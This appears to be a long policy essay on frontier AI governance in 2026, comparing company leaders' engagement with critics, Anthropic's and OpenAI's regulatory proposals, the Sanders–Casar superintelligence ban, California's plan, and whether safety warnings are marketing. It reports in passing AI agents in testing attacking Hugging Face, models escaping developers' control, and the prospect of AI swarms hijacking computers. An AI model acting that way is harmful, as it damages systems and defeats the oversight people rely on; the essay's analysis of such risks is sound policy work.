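Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. Few audiences have more power to act on a warning. But council members usually deliver prepared statements, which is a poor way to find out why a company hasn't stopped developing frontier AI.

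The joint letter *Pacing the Frontier* reveals even less about individual leaders. According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The signatories' seniority is significant, but none of them had to explain what their own company would do in the meantime.

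Researchers on forums can be franker than chief executives, who seldom describe their dilemma plainly. On the same page as Ben's exchange, one commenter asked when the sabotage tests would stop being reliable. Someone answered that a crisis at a lab would probably arise when the company could be confident in a model's safety only if it used expensive or unacceptably intrusive precautions, and its competitors were going to deploy something similar regardless. They added that expensive enough precautions could mostly solve the problem, but might cost too much.

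The closest thing to the debate Ben wants took place in Toronto in June 2023. LeCun, then at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI poses an existential threat. But LeCun thinks the threat is imaginary, so he didn't have to defend building something he believed might kill everyone. None of Altman, Amodei, Hassabis or Musk has faced Hinton, Bengio, Russell or Yudkowsky in a well-known debate.

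A written exchange would probably be a better remedy than a stage debate. A debate rewards quick speakers, and a leader who has already committed his company is more likely to defend himself than to think again. In a written exchange, the critic would choose the questions, specialists could help with the technical answers, and the leader would sign them. The critic could then press any point the leader had dodged. Ben's argument about power requires an answer from the person in charge, but that answer can be written.

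### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that a leader who won every public exchange with critics would still be making decisions for everyone else. Karpf has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Even if the companies' leaders mean well, Karpf doesn't want them to choose the industry's pace or design its rules.

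Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that would eventually apply to Anthropic. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would come from funders with a large stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

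Amodei's essay asks governments to make other developers accept evaluators, so Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself. Karpf partly answers this objection by saying that Amodei wants the government to require what Anthropic already does, in which case Anthropic would give up very little. He also predicts that the company will revise its proposals when they get in its way. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, gives that prediction some support. Karpf would rather rely on public enforcement, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

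His objection is weaker against a company that slows down on its own. No company needs a mandate to build a dangerous system more slowly, and it could wait a long time for one under a president who opposes any slowdown. The objection is much stronger when companies decide what pace is safe, because they are then choosing how much risk everyone else must take.

Leaders with so much public attention may also crowd out other people's ideas. Karpf, for example, favours public enforcement but spends much of his essay on Amodei's plan. Once journalists and officials are discussing a chief executive's proposal, outsiders tend to end up suggesting amendments to it. Outsiders had called for auditors to have deep access before Amodei did, yet after his pledge the AI Evaluator Forum was asking for better terms. However, the outsiders' idea might have made no progress without his backing.

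Campaigners can also reach politicians without help from a company. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how ControlAI, a campaign group, sends cold emails to politicians and advertises to the public. In just over a year it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. These are the group's own figures, and a lawmaker can support a campaign without doing much about it, but they are evidence that politicians will listen to people who don't build AI.

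A leader who wanted to avoid crowding others out could publish a rival proposal on the company's site and let its author criticise the company there. That would be more generous than endorsing the parts of the proposal the company already likes.

### What would count as a meaningful answer?

Four tests would help to separate real engagement from publicity:

1. The leader answers the strongest critics.
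2. The company says in advance what would make it stop.
3. It discloses information that outsiders can check.
4. It accepts decisions made by others, including ones it argued against.

It isn't always obvious who the strongest critics are. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company that isn't a frontier developer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they say they want to engage with the people who think their work will destroy the world, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They replied anyway, and a larger company could do the same. A leader who can't tell which argument to answer can ask Bengio or Russell to pick one, which would also stop him from choosing the weakest. He would need other opponents for other objections, since Ben's list contains only people who worry about extinction. Answering Yudkowsky wouldn't address Whittaker's worries about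 surveillance and jobs.

An outsider should be able to tell whether a company's stopping condition has been met. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if safe AI seemed impossible, and OpenAI's Charter promises to help a careful rival, but each company would judge for itself whether its condition had been met. A company could do better by naming a particular test result or type of incident and asking an outside evaluator to say when it had occurred.

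Disclosure is more credible when it could prove the company wrong. If only the company can verify a safety report, readers mostly have to take it on trust. When evaluators can see the underlying evidence and publish a finding the company dislikes, readers have a reason to believe the favourable findings too.

Accepting other people's decisions is the hardest test, because outsiders learn little from a company's support for a law that requires what the company already does. They learn more when a legislature or court imposes a rule that the company fought and that delays its work or costs it money. The company should then comply without moving the work elsewhere or looking for a loophole. A company could pass the other three tests and still keep every important decision for itself. If Ben is right that nobody granted these leaders their power, they owe more than an explanation of how they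 use it.

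## What have the companies proposed, and how did governments respond?

The companies have proposed many kinds of rules since 2023, which differ most in who could tell a developer to stop, and how early. This matters because a company can accept a decision it argued against only if somebody else has the power to make it. Anthropic's proposals became much stronger on this point between June and November 2026. OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate in 2023 and has since put more weight on shared standards. Neither company has asked for a ban on superintelligence. Donald Trump's administration has accepted voluntary promises but almost none of the proposed binding limits.

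### Inspectors for superintelligence

In May 2023, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post. They wrote that the most advanced AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. They suggested that leading developers might also agree, with the authority's backing, to limit how fast the frontier advanced each year. This limit is close to what Amodei called pacing three years later.

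A few days before the post, Altman had told the Senate that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable systems and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards.

An agency like this could stop a company, but the post didn't explain what would happen if a country refused to join. The IAEA has a similar weakness, since it can report a country to the UN Security Council but can't force it to comply. Altman and his colleagues also dismissed the idea of stopping development altogether, because they thought it would take something like a global surveillance regime and even that might not work.

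OpenAI's April 2026 paper on industrial policy focused instead on how society should adapt to AI's economic effects and share the gains.

### Rules like those for aircraft

Anthropic asked for much less at first. It supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says this was because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. He had seen this problem with Anthropic's own scaling policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up most of the effort.

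He changed his mind after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He now wanted the government to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to keep unsafe models off the market.

The company published a framework alongside the essay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the same threshold the European Union uses to identify its riskiest general-purpose models. The developer would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. For these models, Anthropic proposed that:

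- independent evaluators review the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse;
- the government be able to block or deter a release that poses an unacceptable risk in one of those areas;
- fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations;
- Congress override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as this framework.

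The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wanted safeguards against officials using the blocking power to reward or punish companies for political reasons.

The essay goes well beyond catastrophic risk. Amodei suggests insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. These proposals address several harms that Whittaker accuses the industry of neglecting. He also wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to other countries, which could join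 by meeting its standards.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. They still left a large gap, because they would have let the government block the deployment of a dangerous model but not its training or testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month were in testing, and OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to run the test. Anthropic's framework would have required strong security and a prompt report of the incident.

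### Slowing down together

In June, both companies also raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown. By then, Anthropic was warning about recursive self-improvement. Its typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, although that doesn't mean research was eight times faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agreed with the warning but argued that Anthropic had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

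Both companies endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July letter. The employees had asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown but had not asked it to set a date or a limit, so the companies could endorse the letter without changing their plans.

In September Amodei argued for the slowdown itself. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models show many of the problems researchers need to solve, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He also worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

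His plan has three steps, and companies and governments don't have to take them strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping export controls on chips.

Governments could enforce the first step, but it is unclear who would enforce the second, an agreement between rival companies. That agreement may also be illegal without government help, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The third step depends on two rival governments finding a way to check each other's compliance. The September plan was therefore more ambitious than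 the June framework about controlling the speed of development, but vaguer about who would do so.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same month. On 21 September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* added proposals for a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together, along with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead this work. Common measurements would make almost any later agreement easier to write, but the mechanism is more modest than the inspectorate OpenAI described in 2023.

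### A legal wait before AI builds its successor

Amodei returned to legislation on 30 November with an outline of a law for frontier companies. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI gives the fullest account of its five principles:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents |
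| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency can extend the wait |
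| Pacing | Companies can't train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability until safety has improved to match, and an agency sets those levels |

This closes the gap in the June framework by letting regulators act before a model is released. Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He also says that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

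The newest idea, the speed limit, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no human involvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company takes six months to build each new generation and makes no progress during the wait. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to nine months and cut the pace by a third. If AI later reduced the building time to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four months and cut the pace by three quarters. The rule would therefore slow a runaway acceleration much more than today's progress. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because the company's staff and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait.

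Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he says that Amodei's policies would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Even with a 60-day wait, a company could complete up to six rounds of improvement in a year, which partly supports his view.

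The wording could matter as much as the number of days. A company might avoid the wait by releasing a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last. The exception for safety work may also be hard to define, because a better method for catching a model's mistakes makes the model safer, but the company can also use it to train a more capable one.

The fifth principle has a similar problem. Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no specific thresholds and prefers limits on capability to caps on computing power. Capability is closer to what makes a model dangerous, and better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing. But a regulator can count chips before training starts, while it can only predict what the model will be able to do. If the prediction is too low, the regulator will find out only after the company has built the model.

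Anthropic had also promoted a very different bill a few weeks earlier. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. As Common Dreams describes it, the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft was weaker than the proposals in the June framework and the November essay.

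### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Amodei's. They say the world must keep building smarter AI but should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and ask other leading developers to make the same commitment.

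Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor what a model was doing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Pachocki had suggested a similar system in an essay eight days earlier.

To measure capability, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text one piece at a time:

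perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4, so a lower number is better.

Perplexity is attractive as a shared measure because it is a single number that developers can easily compute on any text none of their models has seen. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how dangerous it is. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because of what they did over many steps. A limit based mainly on perplexity could miss that kind of progress.

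The larger weakness is enforcement. The proposal relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives the government no specific role. OpenAI supports mandatory rules elsewhere, so it may expect the government to adopt the standards later. But the proposal doesn't say who would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, or what would happen to a developer that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards.

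OpenAI gives a good reason for wanting common standards. It says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a disadvantage against its rivals. It therefore has an interest in requiring them to take similar precautions.

### The other developers

Hassabis has argued for international institutions since at least 2025. He would like a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. At Davos in January 2026, he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. That is more than Amodei or Altman has offered, but the condition is so demanding that Google DeepMind may never have to pause.

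In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but he founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

Meta has been the most reluctant to accept outside rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the underlying law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code.

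Common Dreams, which is sympathetic to a ban, considers Amodei's November plan more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, with more explicit limits. The comparison is fair if limited to the written proposals.

### The ban they leave out

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a model review process. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reproduces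 the sponsors' announcement, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution, for companies.

These are the main differences between the bill and the companies' proposals:

| Proposal | Can an outsider block a release? | Can an outsider block training? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Yes | No | The government, using independent tests |
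| Amodei's five principles, November | Yes | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable or safety hasn't kept up | Regulators |
| OpenAI, November | Not specified | Not specified, though developers must show safeguards first | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes | Yes, and permanently for superintelligence | A federal department |

The bill defines superintelligence broadly. According to the summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the term covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Amodei's "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, would almost certainly qualify. The bill would therefore outlaw what Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to build and, unsurprisingly, neither company has proposed anything like it.

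Some of their employees disagree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the bill because he thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

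Amodei calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. The first reason is an objection to America stopping alone. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic ban would not depend on them. Amodei disagrees most sharply with both Scholz and Grace over the third reason.

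Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more practical case against Amodei's approach. They argue that regulators can't sensibly approve models one by one, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what dangers a model will pose. They think companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

A ban doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because officials would still need some of the same missing measurements to recognise superintelligence before a company finished building it. The problem affects the bill's temporary pause less, since the pause would apply to advanced systems without anyone having to prove that a particular one was dangerous. But once the department had written its rules, it too would review models one at a time.

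In June, Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems might one day resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aircraft, and might then need more aggressive regulation. He hasn't said what evidence would convince him that systems had reached that point.

### Washington's answer

In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to show their models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Amodei welcomed the order as incremental progress.

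Sacks was much less receptive to a regulator. In August, he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he thought any such agency would hold back the American technology industry by making models wait for approval. Delays would hurt companies that release new models so often. Amodei's option of licensing several private evaluators would shorten the wait, but the evaluators would compete for the companies' business, which could make them lenient.

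Trump rejected a slowdown at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said of superintelligence, as reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. He didn't seem to know that researchers give "superintelligence" a specific meaning, so he may not have meant the systems that Sanders wants to ban. But he clearly opposed restrictions, as did Bessent, who argued that China would not pause.

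A week later, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee to oversee safety, and an outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to the first one he proposed. It contains nothing like his second, since no signatory has to slow down. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

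The US government has been more willing to restrict China. In his November essay, Amodei asks for tighter controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres. Diario TI reports that new American rules on remote access to chips had already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to South-East Asia. Unlike the accord, these rules bind companies, but Anthropic can't take much credit for them because many people in Washington want to hold China back for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

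By early December, Congress had passed neither the Sanders–Casar bill nor anything resembling the five principles. But Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, and Casar wants the ban to be one of their priorities. Trump could still veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each house.

### Talks with China

On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. The US called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to talk again by November.

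Amodei praised the channel, and it fits his third step. It could prevent one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. But reporting accidents is much easier to agree on than slowing down, because reporting doesn't require either country to give up any capability or let inspectors into its data centres. China's willingness to talk is some evidence against Bessent's assumption that restraint is hopeless, but it isn't evidence that China would accept a limit, particularly one proposed by a country that is also trying to cut off its chip supply.

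### California goes further

The strongest official plan comes from California. In the autumn, Governor Gavin Newsom's government recommended that the state be able to order a model shut down in an emergency, put every major AI company under continuous independent oversight, and require kill switches that the companies' own AIs couldn't disable. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement by capping the computing power a company uses to have AIs do AI research.

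In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls the state's plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. He notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses of the legislature. So far the plan is only a set of recommendations, and Wiblin expects a court challenge.

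California's cap would restrict how much AI research AIs could do at any time, while Amodei's wait restricts how soon a new model can start doing it. A company could wait the required 90 days and then devote all its computers to automated research, but the cap would still apply. However, the state would have to keep lowering the cap as models became more efficient, because they could do more research with the same computing power.

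### The companies' advocacy or the summer's incidents?

The incidents cannot explain all of these events, because some happened first. Trump signed his June order before the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei had already thanked him for it in an essay that month. Amodei thinks policymakers became more open to action because they saw from Mythos Preview that AI threatened cybersecurity. If he is right, policymakers were persuaded by what a company's product could do, after years of warnings had failed to persuade them.

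The incidents probably had a large effect on Congress. In September, ten House members from both parties cited AI agents' escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight. Sanders's office cited the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify his bill. California was suing OpenAI over the attack. But politicians were also preparing for the November elections, and the incidents gave them a reason to act on a view that many voters already held. Even before the incidents, about three-quarters of Californians wanted compulsory safety testing, according to Wiblin.

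The White House Accord is the government action most likely to have resulted from the companies' advocacy. Trump signed it 17 days after Amodei's September essay, and its outside auditor resembles the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed. The companies can take more credit for bringing the idea to the White House than for coming up with it.

The companies' warnings also helped people who wanted much stronger measures than the companies did. Sanders's office pointed out that major developers had promised to pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, and complained that none had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". Even critics who distrust the companies' own solutions have a reason to want them to speak openly, because lawmakers can act on a warning without adopting the company's plan.

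The two causes can't be completely separated, because the incidents also changed what the companies asked for. Amodei says he wants a slowdown because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI has begun to speed up its own development. In June he wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. By November, after several developers had lost control of models they were only testing, he wanted it to be able to stop training as well.

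## Are the warnings a form of marketing or regulatory strategy?

Politicians have used the companies' warnings to argue for banning what the companies are trying to build, which is surprising if the warnings are good for business. Many critics still think the warnings help the companies, and they give four different reasons.

One criticism is that warning about AI's dangers advertises its power. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could wipe out civilisation. A technology that could do that could surely also handle everyday tasks such as answering emails. Whittaker objects that distant dangers distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Sacks and LeCun say that fear helps large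 companies win rules that burden smaller rivals.

Marcus suggests a fourth explanation, that the companies are marketing themselves before their first sale of shares to the public, known as an initial public offering (IPO). In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had filed preliminary paperwork for an IPO, and both were also talking about a possible slowdown. Marcus told Daily Sabah that this talk "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address a public backlash.

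People often make several of these charges at once, but each predicts something different:

| Charge | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Danger advertises power | Companies stress danger when they sell to customers, and customers buy more |
| Distant danger distracts from present harm | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms, and company leaders avoid discussing them |
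| Fear wins useful rules | Companies ask for rules that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves |
| Caution reassures people before a share sale | Promises of restraint cluster before the sale and fade after it |

Serazio's explanation and Marcus's are hard to combine, because a company advertising its power wants to look more dangerous, while one calming investors wants to look more careful. A company could try both with different audiences. But if a critic counts every frightening statement as advertising and every reassuring one as investor relations, no evidence could contradict the critic's theory.

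### Did the companies invent the fear?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Alexander calls all these stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

For the first argument, he cites Hinton, Bengio and a survey by AI Impacts, Grace's research group. The survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He says most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2024, so the answers predate the incidents of 2026.

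Those figures are consistent with the previous round. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. "Over half" is at or just above the top of that range.

The usual objection to such surveys is that worried researchers may be more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are, though Grace leads the surveys and has publicly argued that slowing AI is probably worth trying. But even if worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as others, a survey in which half of respondents were worried would mean that a third of the whole group was. That is still far too many people for the companies to have invented the fear.

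The survey doesn't compare outsiders with insiders, so it doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned." Alexander is also a little careless in saying that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google for about ten years. But Hinton left that job in 2023 so he could warn about AI freely, which supports Alexander's main point.

The 2013 conversation that Alexander uses for his second argument is weaker evidence than he suggests. He says Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that AI leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, confirms the date and the people present (MIRI, 2014). Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

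However, Amodei was one of the sceptics in the room. Yudkowsky described an AI that is supposed to make people happy but measures happiness by counting smiling faces, and so fills the universe with them. According to a summary that every participant approved, Amodei and another guest found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the inside of a question-answering AI. Early in the full transcript, which MIRI also published, Amodei says he is "skeptical" that an AI would necessarily be dangerous because it relied on parts nobody fully understood, although he could see how it might happen.

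The conversation shows that Amodei took AI safety seriously enough to argue about it at length when he had nothing to sell, though in it he didn't give the warnings he gives now.

Alexander has better evidence from 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI. Amodei told a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. He also hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories under something like NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. Amodei already worked in the industry by then, but a presentation to colleagues doesn't work as advertising because customers and investors don't hear it.

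There is also good evidence that Altman was concerned about AI risk before OpenAI existed. In February 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later, he proposed to Musk the laboratory that became OpenAI.

Alexander also argues that such plots would be stupid. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, points out that politicians have responded to the warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. It concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". Other people with a great deal to gain from excitement about AI contradict the warnings. LeCun runs an AI company, and Jensen Huang sold more AI chips than anyone until he left Nvidia in November,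 yet neither warns customers about extinction. Still, this is the weakest of Alexander's three arguments, because companies do sometimes run foolish campaigns.

Together, the three make it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear to sell AI. Even Karpf, who doesn't want the companies' leaders to set the pace of AI, accepts that the insiders believe what they say.

But a sincere person can still choose when to mention a fear, whom to tell, and which remedy to propose. For example, according to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October said in its section on risks to investors that the company had recently chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month, to protect it better against theft. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, in an essay on responsible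 AI. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the two as the same delay, described first as a risk and then as "safety leadership". Both descriptions can be true, and Alexander's arguments about sincerity don't explain why the company used each one when it did.

### Does danger sell AI?

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Her main precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially held back in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous. OpenAI later released it, and she says the only result was more curiosity about the company. She thought Anthropic's announcement of Mythos this April looked similar. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release, made a slick video about it, and gave access only to a few partners, including Apple and Amazon.

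OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was wrong and still attracted attention, but that doesn't show that OpenAI issued it to get attention. Excessive caution would explain the warning just as well. Alexander describes Amodei in those years as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

Olson also cites research going back to the 1940s which found that speakers can be more persuasive if they admit weaknesses in their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. In a 1999 review of such studies, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they raised an objection and rebutted it, but generally less persuasive if they left it unanswered. That gives companies a commercial reason to present solutions along with their warnings, and Olson thinks they increasingly do. Anthropic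 announced Mythos together with a project to repair vulnerable software. OpenAI published its industrial policy paper the same week that Anthropic was describing the dangers of Mythos.

Serazio's own research counts against the idea that companies use danger to sell AI. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He mentions advertisements in which AI organises a book club or helps write a child's fan letter. When companies pay to reach customers, they apparently prefer to make AI look useful and friendly. Serazio could answer that the warnings and the commercials serve different purposes, because he thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be.

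Businesses can also judge a model without hearing about extinction, since those that use it to write code can see whether the code works. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that much of it came from customers using its models to write code.

The advertising charge is more plausible for warnings about specific abilities than for warnings that AI might kill everyone, which don't describe a feature anyone wants to buy. A bank or a software company would pay for a model that finds software flaws human experts have missed, so a company that says its model can do this is also describing a selling point.

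### Do people forget about present harms?

The technology journalist Brian Merchant shares Whittaker's worry that the extinction story serves the companies. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), he says the story leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

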